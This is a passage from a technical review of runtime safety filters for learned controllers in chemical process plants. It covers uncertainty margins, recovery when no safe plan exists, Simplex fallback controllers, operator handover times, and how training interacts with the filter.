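The number z depends on the accepted risk per step. For a risk of 1 in 10,000, z is about 3.7, so a standard deviation of 1.5 cm in a tank's forecast would tighten the limit by 5.6 cm. This calculation takes much less computation than simulating random futures. According to a formula that Goodall and Belardinelli quote, an older sampling method would need about 46,000 simulations per check to confirm that risk with 99% confidence.

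Over 1,000 steps at this risk, the guarantee is only 90%. A plant that checks once a minute and accepts a 1% risk per year would need a risk of about 1 in 50 million per check, which makes z about 5.5. No plant has enough data to show that its forecast errors still follow a normal distribution that far from the mean.

Goodall and Belardinelli tested the shield on nine toy problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and on one simulated hopping robot. By the end of training it prevented all violations, though some occurred early, while the model was still poorly calibrated. Preventing violations lowered the reward in some tasks. When the cart also had to reach a target speed, the shielded policy got a reward of 30.7, against 171 for a method that let the pole fall in about a fifth of runs. With the hopping robot, the shield intervened at every step, so the backup controller chose every action.

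The method also needs a backup controller and a region where that controller is proven safe before the Gaussian process has learned anything. A plant may have a suitable PID or MPC controller, but proving where it is safe requires a model, which may also be wrong.

*Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (Tonini, Rastegarpour and colleagues, 2026) gives an example closer to a plant, a simulation of three connected water tanks with three valves. The controller combines a linear model with a Gaussian process that learns what the linear model leaves out, such as a leak or a gradual change in how easily water flows through an opening. Each action must bring the tanks closer to a safe operating point even with the largest model error that is plausible under the Gaussian process.

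With this safety layer, the levels stayed within their limits in all five rounds of tests. But this was a mild test, since without the layer one level fell to 44.8%, only 0.2 percentage points below its limit.

The calibration results are more useful. A 95% interval should contain the true value 95% of the time, but with one common type of Gaussian process, the intervals for the second tank contained it only 54% of the time. On a simpler test system, the same type explained 91% of the variation, but its 95% intervals contained the true value only 34% of the time. A model can therefore be accurate on average while its intervals are far too narrow for a safety filter.

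The full Gaussian process took 66.5 seconds per prediction, too slow for a controller that had to act every second. A simplified version took 0.03 seconds. Its intervals were right about 94% of the time on average across the three tanks, but only 83% of the time for the second tank. Engineers should therefore check calibration separately for each variable that has a safety limit.

Old data can also make a Gaussian process overconfident. If it was trained on data from a clean heat exchanger, it gives small standard deviations at the usual flows and temperatures, where it has plenty of data, even after the exchanger has become dirty.

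### Adjusting the margin as errors appear

Adaptive conformal filtering responds to such changes by widening the margin when recent predictions have been too optimistic. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) applies it to a filter that estimates a safety value for each action. The value is roughly the closest the system would come to danger if the safest known policy took over after that action.

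After each step, the filter compares its estimate with a new one based on what actually happened, and records by how much the first was too high. It then chooses a margin q large enough to cover a share 1 − αₜ of the errors recorded so far. Leaving out a discount factor, the policy keeps control only if

estimated safety value − q ≥ required safety value.

The filter also updates αₜ:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ),

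where α is the target error rate, λ sets the speed of adjustment, and errₜ is 1 if the last error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, as in one of the experiments, each such error lowers αₜ by 0.04 and each success raises it by 0.01. Starting from 0.2, five errors in a row bring αₜ to zero. The margin then becomes infinite, and the safe policy takes over.

The same rule could return control to the original policy after a single step. That may be fine for a car, but a plant whose handover takes three minutes would need to stay under the backup controller for a minimum time.

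The method guarantees that the long-run share of errors larger than the margin approaches α, even if the maximum error is unknown and the errors aren't normally distributed. But this is only an average over time, so those errors could all fall in the one hour when the plant is in danger. The guarantee is also weak at first. For a target of 1 in 1,000 with the same λ, the bound on the deviation from the target is larger than the target itself for the first 21,000 checks, or about two weeks at one check a minute.

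Huriot and colleagues tested the filter on two simulated cars that steered using camera images. In the harder task, the car had to reach goals among fixed and movable obstacles.

| Controller | Unsafe steps per 1,000 | Steps under the safe policy | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy alone | 287 | – | 5.9 |
| Filter with a fixed threshold | 140 | 435 | 1.2 |
| Adaptive filter, α = 0.5 | 54 | 438 | 1.0 |
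| Adaptive filter, α = 0.1 | 20 | 463 | 0.8 |

The adaptive filter with α = 0.1 had one-seventh as many unsafe steps as the fixed threshold and used the safe policy only slightly more. But a step counted as unsafe when the learned safety value was too low, not when the car hit something. If that value is wrong in the same way before and after a step, the filter records no error. In a plant, the comparison should use measured temperatures and levels instead.

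### When no safe plan exists

An unexpected disturbance can push the plant into a state from which the simulator finds no safe plan. The predictive filter described earlier then falls back on its last stored plan, but that plan may no longer be safe because its forecast did not include the disturbance.

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, add a recovery method. At each step, the filter first solves a relaxed problem in which predicted states may exceed their limits, and finds the plan with the smallest total excess:

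h(x) = min ( w·ξ_N + ξ₀ + ξ₁ + … + ξ_N₋₁ ).

Here ξᵢ is the excess at step i, and the large weight w strongly favors plans that end in a safe region. The filter then solves its usual problem with those excesses allowed and chooses the permitted action closest to the policy's. If h is zero, a plan without violations exists and the filter works much as before.

In the tank with a slow valve, the level is measured as a fraction of the limit, and its rise per step can change by at most 0.1 from one step to the next. Suppose a surge brings the level to 0.9, rising by 0.2 per step. Even with full braking, the level goes to 1.1, 1.2, 1.2 and 1.1 before it returns below the limit. The ordinary filter finds no plan, but the relaxed one finds a plan with a total excess of 0.6.

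One step later the level is 1.1, and the total excess is still 0.6, because the present violation now counts too. To make the total fall at every step, Wabersich and Zeilinger make the limits slightly stricter for later steps of the plan. They prove that the system then returns to the safe region if it starts close enough and no further disturbance occurs. In simulations of a two-variable system and a car that had left its lane, all the recoveries they show succeed.

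This method suits limits that a plant can exceed briefly, such as an alarm level or a product specification, but not limits such as a vessel's bursting pressure. The recovery plan comes from the same simulator that has just been wrong, so the simulator should be realigned first if there is time.

Solving two optimisation problems at every step is slow. Didier and Zeilinger (2024), in *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems*, train a neural network to estimate h, so the filter only has to predict one step ahead. On a simulated pendulum, this cut the average computing time from 21 to 11 milliseconds. They also prove that if the network's errors and the disturbances are small enough, the system returns to the neighbourhood of the safe region, though not necessarily to the safe region itself.

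A poor approximation can cause many unnecessary interventions. When Didier and Zeilinger deliberately used a network too small for the task, the filter's total corrections inside the safe region were nine times as large as those of the exact method. Training the network to give negative values inside that region, instead of zero, reduced the ratio to 3.5.

### Can a filter cope with unfamiliar surroundings?

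*SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, 2026) tests whether checking for a way to recover still works in surroundings that were not part of the policy's training. The test uses a four-legged robot that navigates around obstacles with a laser scanner. The filter checks whether the robot could still stop without a collision, using 120 directions at each of 20 future moments. It combines these 2,400 conditions into one, so it can calculate the smallest correction with a formula instead of an optimiser. A check takes 2.5 milliseconds, compared with 30.5 for the direct method.

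The table shows how often the robot reached its goal. The second method makes the same checks but uses an optimiser, and the third checks only the current distance to obstacles.

| Surroundings | SAFTER | Same checks with an optimiser | Present distance only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated: similar to training | 98.8% | 99.4% | 69.0% |
| Simulated: narrower passages | 88.6% | 75.0% | 48.4% |
| Simulated: new shapes and tighter gaps | 61.4% | 67.4% | 33.8% |
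| Real robot, first map | 73.3% | – | 56.7% |
| Real robot, second map | 76.7% | – | 16.7% |

Checking for a way to recover clearly helped, although the policies also differed because each had trained with its own filter. The version with an optimiser did better than SAFTER in the least familiar surroundings. On the first real map, the best competing method succeeded in 19 of 30 trials (63.3%), only three fewer than SAFTER.

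Even so, SAFTER failed in 38.6% of runs in the least familiar surroundings, although Cinun and Hu had proved that it keeps the robot safe. The proof applies to a simplified robot that adjusts its motion continuously, while the real filter acts ten times a second on limited scanner data. Similarly, a proof that a filter keeps a simulated plant safe would not guarantee that it keeps the real plant safe. The test also changed only the obstacles, not how the robot moves, so it is weak evidence of how a filter would perform in a plant whose heat exchanger has become dirty or whose catalyst has aged.

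### One mistake can mislead both the policy and the filter

Suppose engineers have trained a reactor's policy on the same simulator that the filter uses. The coolant is at 80 °C, and the policy sets the feed so that the reaction alone would warm the contents by 3 °C a minute. In the simulator, cooling removes 0.2 °C a minute for each degree the contents are above the coolant temperature, so the reactor settles at 80 + 3/0.2 = 95 °C. This is below the 96 °C limit, so the filter allows the feed. In the real plant, dirt has reduced the cooling rate to 0.16 °C a minute per degree, so the temperature rises toward 80 + 3/0.16 = 98.75 °C. The simulator still predicts 95 °C at every check, so the filter does not act until the measured temperature passes the limit.

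Training makes such a coincidence more likely. A higher feed earns more reward, so the policy learns to run as close to 96 °C as the simulator allows. If the simulator overestimates the cooling in some states, those states appear to offer unusually high reward, and training steers the policy towards them.

A filter can be much less effective when it shares errors with the policy. Suppose the policy proposes a harmful command once in 1,000 hours, and the filter misses one in 20 of them. If the filter's errors are unrelated to the policy's, a harmful command gets through about once in 20,000 hours. If half of the harmful commands come from an error that the filter shares, it misses all of those and one in 20 of the rest, so a harmful command gets through about once in 1,900 hours.

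One remedy is to give the filter a separate model. As with voting among simulators, this helps only to the extent that the models' errors differ, so different people should build the second model from different data. A second model adds building and maintenance costs, and it will probably be simpler, so the filter will need wider safety margins.

Another option is to correct the simulator with plant data. *Soft Sensors and Process Control using AI and Dynamic Simulation* (2022) describes a reinforcement-learning agent that adjusts a simulator's parameters until its output matches the plant's. *Real-time optimization with online learning for pressure swing adsorption* (De Menezes Rebello, 2026) takes a similar approach with a neural-network model of a gas-separation process. When the plant's accumulated deviation from a reference crosses a threshold, the method generates new samples around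 the current operating point and retrains the network on them. Such updates could correct the cooling rate in the example above, but they improve the model where the plant is already running, and the filter also needs accurate forecasts near the limits.

*Simple physical bounds* are the most independent check because they don't use the simulator. If the pump can deliver at most 0.30 m³/min, the level in the filling tank can't rise by more than 0.15 m per minute, even with the outlet closed. In the four minutes allowed for the check interval and the handover, the level could rise by 0.60 m, so this check has to stop the policy at 2.4 m to stay below the trip at 3.0 m. The earlier examples began at that level. If a separate flow meter confirms that at least 0.10 m³/min is leaving the tank, the stopping point rises to 2.6 m. The bound is unlikely to be wrong, but it prevents the policy from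 using a large part of the tank.

For most plants, it seems best to use the simulator for everyday corrections and to add a simple limit, set just inside the trip point, on the few variables that could cause a serious accident. A separate model is worth building where the simple limit would restrict the policy too much.

### Fast models and detailed models

An accurate but slow simulator can be less useful than a crude, fast one. Suppose the level in the filling tank is rising by 4 cm a minute. A detailed simulator might predict the level to within 2 cm but take five minutes to run, and by then the level has risen 20 cm. A simple model that is wrong by 12 cm but runs in a second would be more useful.

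Kubosawa and colleagues, from NEC, the research institute AIST and the University of Tokyo, tested their neural replica of a simulator on a real methanol distillation plant at a Mitsui Chemicals training centre. The network calculates how fast each variable changes, and a standard numerical method turns those rates into a forecast. Unlike the original commercial simulator, the replica also directly gives the effect of a small change in each action on the result, so an optimiser can find good actions quickly.

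The replica was part of a model predictive controller, not a safety filter. Every minute, the system used the last ten minutes of measurements to estimate conditions that no sensor measured, such as the column's heat loss to the air, and then planned the next 60 minutes. Every five minutes, it sent new set points for the steam and for the liquid returned to the top of the column.

Kubosawa and colleagues sprayed water on the column for 40 minutes to imitate heavy rain. The controller brought the column's temperatures back to normal, although the methanol content of the bottom product, which should be nearly pure water, rose slightly above its acceptable range. The bottom product stayed out of range for much longer under a policy trained by reinforcement learning, but they tested that policy only on the simulator, with the rain's effect estimated from the plant run. They attribute the policy's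 slower response to the gap between training and reality. In their view, training in advance helps little when the disturbance is new, while an MPC can replan.

The experiment shows that a replica can be fast and accurate enough to control a real column during a disturbance it can't measure directly. A safety filter must also predict rare and dangerous states. Kubosawa and colleagues note that this kind of network may be unsuitable for sudden changes of mode. Many safety events are such changes, for example a relief valve opening or a pump tripping.

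A filter that uses a replica also needs a wider margin. If the replica stays within 2 cm of the simulator over 12 minutes, and the simulator within 12 cm of the plant, the limit for the filling tank has to fall from 2.8 to 2.66 m. The filter could use the replica for every check and run the detailed simulator in the background on the predictions that come closest to the limit. Engineers could then see where the replica differs from the simulator, but they could find the errors it copied from the simulator only by comparing it with the plant.

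## Who or what takes over after an intervention?

After the filter stops the policy, control can pass to an operator, a PID loop, an MPC or a controller built for recovery. The filter can also leave every valve where it is or start a controlled plant shutdown.

### Simplex: a simple controller behind a complex one

The Simplex architecture pairs an unproven controller with a trusted one. It began as a way to upgrade feedback control and radar systems safely while they were running. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a process improvement that worked on a pilot plant but never reached production, because the last change to the control code had halted the process and the line manager would not risk another. With Simplex, new software could run the plant while a trusted unit stood ready to take over.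 In one demonstration, audience members put bugs into running software that was balancing a pendulum, and control never became worse than under the trusted unit.

Sha's 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* set out the general principle, which Crenshaw (2008) summarises as switching between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one. Sha explains in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* that it may be impossible to tell whether a complex controller's command is correct, but it is enough to know that the simple controller could still stabilise the system afterwards. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a new, complex controller for normal flight and a secondary controller that uses control laws from the older 747. The aircraft should stay within the conditions that the 747's laws can handle.

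Process plants often already have a similar arrangement. The 2024 survey *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* notes that learned methods are usually added on top of the PID loops, so the loops remain after the learned controller is stopped.

The simple controller also needs protection from faults in the complex one. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a design that runs the two in separate software domains on one computer and reserves memory bandwidth so that one domain cannot use up what the other needs.

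In the original design, engineers had to prove the simple backup controller safe in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks during operation. An MPC or even a neural network can then be the backup, even if it occasionally outputs an unsafe command. This suits process plants, where an MPC may have run well for years without a formal proof of safety.

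Neither approach helps if the backup relies on broken equipment. If the filter stopped the policy because a cooling valve had stuck, a backup that needs the same valve may fail too.

### Where control can go

| Destination | How quickly it acts | What it must know | When it is the wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the last output | At once | Only the last command | The last command is the problem, or the plant is drifting |
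| PID loops | Seconds, plus the valve's travel time | Current measurements, a suitable set point and the valve's position | Several variables need coordinated changes, or a valve has reached its limit |
| MPC | One control step, often a minute or so | An accurate plant model and the unmeasured states | The stop came from an error in a model that the MPC shares |
| Dedicated backup controller | One control step | Which states it can recover from, and a safe state to aim for | The plant has left those states, or equipment the backup needs has failed |
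| Operator | Minutes | What went wrong, what the policy was doing and which actions remain | The hazard develops faster than a person can diagnose it |
| Controlled plant shutdown | Seconds to begin, up to hours to finish | The correct order of steps and the real valve positions | A milder response would keep the plant safe |

Holding the last output is reasonable when a forecast arrives late and the plant is steady, but the hold needs a time limit. In the filling tank described earlier, holding the outflow at 0.12 m³/min leads to a trip in 15 minutes.

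If the policy only tunes a PID loop, the fallback can be the loop's old settings. *Stability-Preserving Automatic Tuning of PID Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2021) does this by returning to a stable baseline controller when a reward-based measure crosses a threshold.

A dedicated backup controller can have far fewer functions than the policy it replaces. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that Simplex does not require the two controllers to offer the same functions. For the acrylic-resin reactor, a backup might only close the feeds and turn the cooling to maximum. It must still correct a dangerous course before a deadline, and *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (Adhikary and Dey, 2026) criticises existing design methods for ignoring that deadline.

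### Starting from the present valve position

A replacement controller can disturb the plant if its first output differs from the policy's last one. *Bumpless transfer* prevents this by making the two outputs equal.

A PI controller, a PID controller without the derivative term, calculates

output = gain × error + integral term.

The integral term carries the accumulated effect of past errors. McMillan, in *What Is the Definition of PID Bumpless Transfer?*, gives the rule for setting it at the handover: subtract the gain times the error from the present output. Suppose the policy has left a steam valve at 60%, the gain is 2, and the temperature is 5% of the measuring range below its set point. The integral term should then start at

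60 − 2 × 5 = 50%.

If the integral term were still at 20% from the last time the loop ran, the first output would be 2 × 5 + 20 = 30%, and the valve would close from 60% to 30% at once. With an integral time of 10 minutes, a constant error of 5% would raise the output by one percentage point a minute, so the valve would need half an hour to return to 60%.

A standby loop can avoid the jump by tracking the active controller's output, as in MathWorks' *Bumpless Control Transfer with a Two-Degree-of-Freedom PID Controller*. An incremental controller, which calculates changes to the valve position instead of the position itself, can also avoid it. *Practical Active Disturbance Rejection Control* (2019) shows smooth transfers between incremental controllers at steady state and while the process is still responding to a change.

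A smooth transfer can preserve the danger that caused the stop. Suppose the filter stopped the policy because a 60% steam flow would overheat the vessel in ten minutes. The PI controller then takes over at 60%. It has no access to the forecast, and the temperature is still below its set point, so it opens the valve further. The handover should therefore include a lower set point or a cap on the valve, even if that means a deliberate jump in steam flow.

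Many control systems change a loop's set point to the current measurement when the loop switches to automatic, a feature McMillan treats as optional. This could be harmful after the filter stops a policy. If the policy had let a reactor drift from 90 °C to 100 °C, the loop would then act to hold it at 100 °C.

### The latest safe moment

The time available for a handover depends on what the replacement can do. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes a rover whose backup controller brakes as hard as it can. Stopping from speed v with deceleration a takes a distance of v²/(2a). At 2 m/s, a rover that brakes at 1 m/s² needs 2 m to stop. With brakes half as strong it needs 4 m, so the backup has to take over twice as far from an obstacle.

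In the filling tank, where the level rises by 4 cm a minute towards the trip, a replacement that needs three minutes to take effect must start by the time the level reaches 2.88 m, while one that needs one minute can wait until 2.96 m. But if the replacement can raise the outflow only to 0.18 m³/min, against an inflow of 0.20 m³/min, the level continues to rise by 1 cm a minute, and an earlier handover would only delay the trip.

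The filter also needs a margin for the time between checks. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common rule in which the margin is the fastest possible rate of change multiplied by the time step. The filter switches to the backup when the system comes within that margin of the edge of the region from which the backup can recover. With its outlet closed, the tank fills by 10 cm a minute, so checks a minute apart would call for a 10 cm margin.

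### When stopping the policy is dangerous

Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi treat the safety controller as optional for fail-safe equipment, which causes no damage when it fails. A conveyor belt may come to rest when its controller stops, but a reactor full of hot, reacting material can still be dangerous.

During start-up, a PID loop tuned for normal running can do the wrong thing. Suppose a cold vessel is 40% of the measuring range below its normal temperature, and the loop takes over smoothly with the steam valve at 20%. With its gain and integral time unchanged, the loop opens the valve by eight percentage points a minute, so the valve is fully open in ten minutes. Such rapid heating could damage the equipment. A better fallback is a planned holding point in the start-up sequence, such as keeping the vessel at its present temperature.

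If the filter stops a policy halfway through a *feed change*, such as a refinery's switch to a different crude oil, the PID loops may hold some set points suited to the old crude and others suited to the new one. Whoever or whatever takes over needs a complete set of set points for the mixture now in the plant, or a plan for finishing the change.

In a developing runaway, the cooling valve may already be fully open, so a PID loop cannot add more cooling. Calling an operator may use up the remaining time. The filter should hand control directly to a backup that can cut the feeds, and the safety instrumented system must still be able to trip the plant.

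A plant shutdown has its own risks. Chemical Processing's *How Good Are Techniques For Handling Abnormal Situations?* (2021) describes a simulated ethylene plant that lost a refrigeration compressor. Closing valves, shutting off pumps and burning off excess gas took an operator about 120 control moves, or about eight with automation that brings the plant to a safe holding state. According to the article, leaks and releases also become more likely during such outages because pressures and temperatures change suddenly.

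### How long does a person need?

An operator who takes over from a policy has to notice the handover, work out what is happening and choose an action. Control-room studies measure different parts of this process, so the times they report are not directly comparable.

In *Quantifying the Effectiveness of an Alarm Management System through Human Factors Studies*, Adhitya, Cheng and colleagues timed only how long 61 chemical engineering students took to diagnose faults in a simulated distillation unit. The median time was 126 seconds with ordinary alarms and 101 seconds when the display also predicted alarms. The predictions did not make the diagnoses more accurate. The average score was 0.70 out of 1 without them and 0.65 with them, a difference that could be due to chance. A filter's forecast may likewise alert an operator sooner without explaining the fault.

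Two minutes is probably optimistic for a real takeover. The students were expecting a fault, chose their answer from a short list and did not have to correct anything.

Handling a whole abnormal situation takes longer. In a study by NovaChem and the ASM Consortium, cited by PTQ (2025), it took 18.1 minutes with traditional displays and 10.6 minutes with advanced ones, and the success rate rose from 70% to 96%. If the tank's operator needed 10.6 minutes, the handover would have to happen by the time the level reached 2.58 m. With 18.1 minutes, it would have to happen at 2.28 m, about three minutes before the example begins. Opening one outlet valve should be quicker than the tasks in that study, but these times are averages, and a safety design has to allow for slower responses.

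*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) measured how quickly people switched a failed control from automatic to manual. The 92 participants, mostly students, ran a simulated formaldehyde plant. Prioritising the alarms or putting the procedures on screen made no clear difference to how quickly they switched. An AI assistant that identified the fault and listed the recovery steps made people faster in the two simpler scenarios, but not in the hardest one, which flooded them with alarms. Help with diagnosis may therefore be least effective in the most difficult handovers.

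The ethylene study is the most realistic of these because its participants were 11 working operators. Each had to deal with the compressor failure while finding a valve that was open but displayed as closed. Advanced alarms and automated shutdown steps together cut response time, workload and the amount of gas burned by 35–70%. But the operators knew beforehand that the compressor would trip and a valve would fail, so the study did not test how they respond to unexpected failures.

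None of these four studies measured how operators' skills change after a policy has run the plant for months. Amazu and colleagues warn that people who have been out of the loop suddenly become essential when the automation fails. Direct evidence on lost skill comes mainly from aviation, and most measured takeover times come from driving. Neither field provides a reliable figure for control rooms. A driver usually returns to a familiar task within seconds, but an operator may have to reconstruct hours of the policy's decisions.

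A very reliable policy also leaves operators with little practice. If a plant has two stops a year and five shift crews, each crew handles one about every two and a half years. Regular simulator exercises could make up for this, especially if they start in the unusual states where the policy tends to operate and include an unannounced fault.

The Liaison Council requires alerts to come early enough for people to prevent an accident. Its example is abnormalities that become apparent 20 to 30 minutes or even days later. Direct handover to a person makes sense only when the plant will stay safe until that person acts, so for a filter with a 12-minute horizon, it seems safer to hand control to an automatic backup first and let the operator decide what to do next.

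### Giving control back

In traditional Simplex, the backup keeps control indefinitely, according to Phan and colleagues. This is the strictest form of *latching*, in which a stop remains in force until something resets it. It is simple and safe, but after one false stop a plant could lose months of the learned policy's better performance.

Phan and colleagues propose two conditions for automatically returning control to the learned controller. One is that the controller would not trigger another stop when simulated for a number of steps. The other is that the system is a set distance inside the stopping boundary. Both are stricter than requiring only that the condition for a stop no longer holds. This gap between the thresholds for stopping and returning is called *hysteresis*. For example, a filter that stops the policy at a predicted temperature of 104 °C might return control only after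 the predicted temperature has stayed below 100 °C for 30 minutes.

Without such a gap, a forecast that wavers between 103.9 and 104.1 °C could switch controllers at every check. Besides wearing out valves, this can make the plant unstable even if both controllers are stable on their own, as *Reinforcement Learning based Design of Linear Fixed Structure Controllers* (2020) points out. An invented example shows how. Let T and P be the deviations of temperature and pressure from their targets, in suitable units. At each step, the two controllers change them as follows:

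- Controller A: new T = 2P, new P = 0
- Controller B: new T = 0, new P = 2T

Either controller alone removes any deviation within two steps. But if they alternate at every step, starting with A, a pressure deviation of 1 becomes a temperature deviation of 2, then a pressure deviation of 4, and keeps doubling until it reaches 1,024 after ten steps. Requiring each controller to run for a minimum time prevents this, because it can then finish its correction before the next switch.

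The simulated return test is less reliable when a mismatch between the simulator and the plant caused the stop. If the outlet valve is stuck in the plant but works in the simulator, the policy will appear ready to return. Someone should find and fix the cause before the policy returns, or at least confirm that the valve responds to a small test movement.

The policy should also run in *shadow mode* before it returns, receiving live measurements without its commands being applied. Sha and colleagues used this method for software upgrades in 1995, replacing the old unit only after the new unit's outputs had settled. A learned policy's commands do not have to match the PID loop's, since the plant uses the policy because it acts differently, but they should be steady and pass the filter. The plant can then move gradually from the loop's last output to the policy's.

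Who should authorise a return to the policy depends on why it was stopped. After a brief loss of a sensor signal, the filter could reconnect the policy automatically once the signal is back and the plant is steady. If the simulator predicted that a limit would be broken, an operator should check the cause before confirming the return. After repeated stops, or any sign that the simulator is wrong, the decision should go to an engineer who can change the policy, the model or the limits. Automatic returns also need a cap, perhaps two in a day, after which the stop stays in force until someone resets it. Otherwise a persistent fault could cause the same handover repeatedly, with a risk of error each time.

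## Should the policy be trained with the filter in place?

Engineers can train a policy without the filter and add it when they connect the policy to the plant, or they can run every training action through the filter from the start. Either option is possible on a simulator, because an accident there does no damage. Training on real equipment requires the filter from the first action.

### Training without the filter

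Suppose a reactor must stay below 110 °C and is more profitable the hotter it runs. A policy trained without the filter, but with a large penalty for passing 110 °C, might learn to run at 108 °C. The filter acts at a predicted 104 °C to allow for errors in the simulator, so it intervenes at almost every check even though the policy has learned its task well.

The result depends on the type of filter. A filter that corrects actions holds the reactor near 104 °C, so in practice the filter is controlling the reactor. A filter that stops the policy disconnects it again soon after each time it is reconnected. A filter that switches to a backup controller for one step at a time can make the temperature swing, because the backup cools the reactor and the policy then heats it again. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* cites earlier studies that found this "chattering"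 in policies trained without knowledge of their filter.

*FAITH* (2026) tested this by training the policy without the filter. The policy then earned less reward, because it had not adapted to the filter. Adding a shield only after training may also explain much of the 39% cost difference between the two shields that Brorholt and colleagues compared.

Training without the filter still has advantages. Engineers can change the filter without retraining the policy, and its training data include states beyond the limits. Training is also faster. If a filter takes half a second per check, it adds almost six days to a million training steps.

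### Training behind the filter

A policy trained with the filter in place can't run above 104 °C, so training searches for the best way to operate below that limit. It also devotes less time to actions that would end in an accident.

A policy trained with the filter in place may be dangerous without it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant et al., 2025) describes the result as an unsafe policy in a safeguarded environment. Because the filter keeps dangerous actions from overheating the reactor during training, nothing trains the policy to stop proposing them. If an operator later bypasses the filter, the plant will carry out the first dangerous action the policy proposes.

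How far this dependence goes is largely a matter of what the learning algorithm records when the filter replaces an action.

### What should the learner record?

In an earlier example, a policy commanded a steam valve to open to 70%, and the filter reduced this to 52%. Suppose the reward at this step is 0.1 for each percentage point the valve is actually open, so 52% earns 5.2. The learner could record that 70% earned 5.2, that 52% earned 5.2, or that 70% earned 5.2 minus a penalty.

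*Recording the proposed action* treats the filter as part of the plant. The record is consistent, because proposing 70% in this state does lead to a reward of 5.2, but proposing 55% or 100% leads to the same reward. The filter maps many unsafe proposals to the same safe action, which Markgraf and colleagues call *action aliasing*. Nothing in the record then distinguishes a slightly unsafe proposal from an extreme one, so the policy can drift towards 100% without losing any reward.

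*Recording the executed action* gives the learner accurate data about the plant, but no data about unsafe actions. Many algorithms train a second network, the critic, to estimate the total reward that follows each action, and adjust the policy towards actions with higher estimates. If the recorded data give a total reward of 4.5 for a 45% opening and 5.2 for 52%, the critic may extrapolate to 7.0 for 70%. The policy then keeps proposing 70%, and the filter has to replace it each time.

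Yun and colleagues store only executed actions, but they avoid this error by also passing the policy's proposals through the filter during each policy update. The critic then evaluates 52% instead of 70%. The gradient also passes through the filter, so the update accounts for how a small change in the proposal would change the executed action.

That calculation can produce a gradient of zero. If the proposal changes from 70% to 71%, the executed action is still 52%, so the policy learns nothing from this state. When the policy controls several settings, the filter removes only the part of the gradient that points straight at the limit, and the policy can still learn to move along the limit.

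*Adding a penalty* lowers the reward for unsafe proposals, which encourages the learner to make safe ones. The table compares a fixed penalty of 1 with a penalty of 0.1 per percentage point of correction.

| Proposed opening | Executed opening | Reward, no penalty | Reward, fixed penalty | Reward, proportional penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 45% | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 52% | 52% | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
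| 55% | 52% | 5.2 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| 70% | 52% | 5.2 | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| 100% | 52% | 5.2 | 4.2 | 0.4 |

The fixed penalty is the same for 70% and 100%, so small changes to the proposal bring no improvement. The proportional penalty shrinks as the proposal moves back towards 52%. According to Markgraf and colleagues, agents trained with proportional penalties often did better in earlier experiments than those trained with fixed penalties or none, and a later study confirmed this on a real quadrotor drone.

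Markgraf and colleagues also compared treating the filter as part of the environment with building it into the policy and differentiating through it. They proved that the best achievable result is the same for both approaches under mild assumptions. In their experiments, aliasing did more harm when the filter was part of the policy, but with a suitable penalty this approach matched or beat the other in a range of tasks.

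These records suit a filter that blocks or corrects actions. If the filter stops the policy instead, the simplest approach is to end the training episode there. When rewards are positive, the policy loses all future reward and learns to avoid stops. When they are negative, for example because they penalize energy use, ending early raises the total reward, so the policy learns to trigger stops. The final reward then has to include a penalty larger than the negative reward the policy would avoid by stopping early.

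### When does the filter cost nothing?

In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen, Hu and Fisac prove that an ideal filter does not limit how good a policy can become, although many researchers have assumed that filters do. The ideal filter is the φ introduced at the start, with the largest possible safe set. Its output φ(s, a) is always safe, and it passes safe actions unchanged.

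According to the theorem, training with this filter has three properties. The plant never leaves the safe set, however bad the policy is at first. An algorithm that converges on ordinary problems still converges. The resulting policy, run with the same filter, gets as much reward as the best policy that never breaks a limit.

The proof of the third claim compares two equations. Let V(s) be the highest total reward obtainable from state s. For training behind the filter,

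V(s) = max over all actions a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E[V(s′)] },

where s′ is the state that follows the executed action φ(s, a). For the best safe policy without a filter,

V(s) = max over safe actions a of { r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] }.

The output φ(s, a) is always a safe action, and every safe action is the output for some proposal a, because the filter passes safe actions unchanged. Both equations therefore take the maximum over the same set. Because γ is below 1, each equation has only one solution, so the two values of V are equal.

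The result no longer holds if the filter is so cautious that it changes safe actions. Suppose the steam valve could safely open to 60%, but the filter allows only 52%. The first maximum then leaves out openings between 52% and 60%. Training still converges, but only to the best policy under that filter, and more training can't recover the difference because the filter never lets the valve open past 52%. A penalty for corrections makes the policy learn the same excess caution, which it may keep even after engineers relax the filter.

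A filter that disconnects the policy for half an hour also blocks safe actions. The theorem therefore supports filters that correct single actions much more than filters that stop the policy.

The other assumptions are that training starts in the safe set, rewards are bounded, and the plant, the reward and the filter don't change over time. But plants foul and age, and some of the filters described earlier adjust their margins as they run. Engineers could partly deal with these changes by giving the policy the current margin as an extra input, so it can learn a different action for each margin. The theorem also sets no limit on how long training takes.

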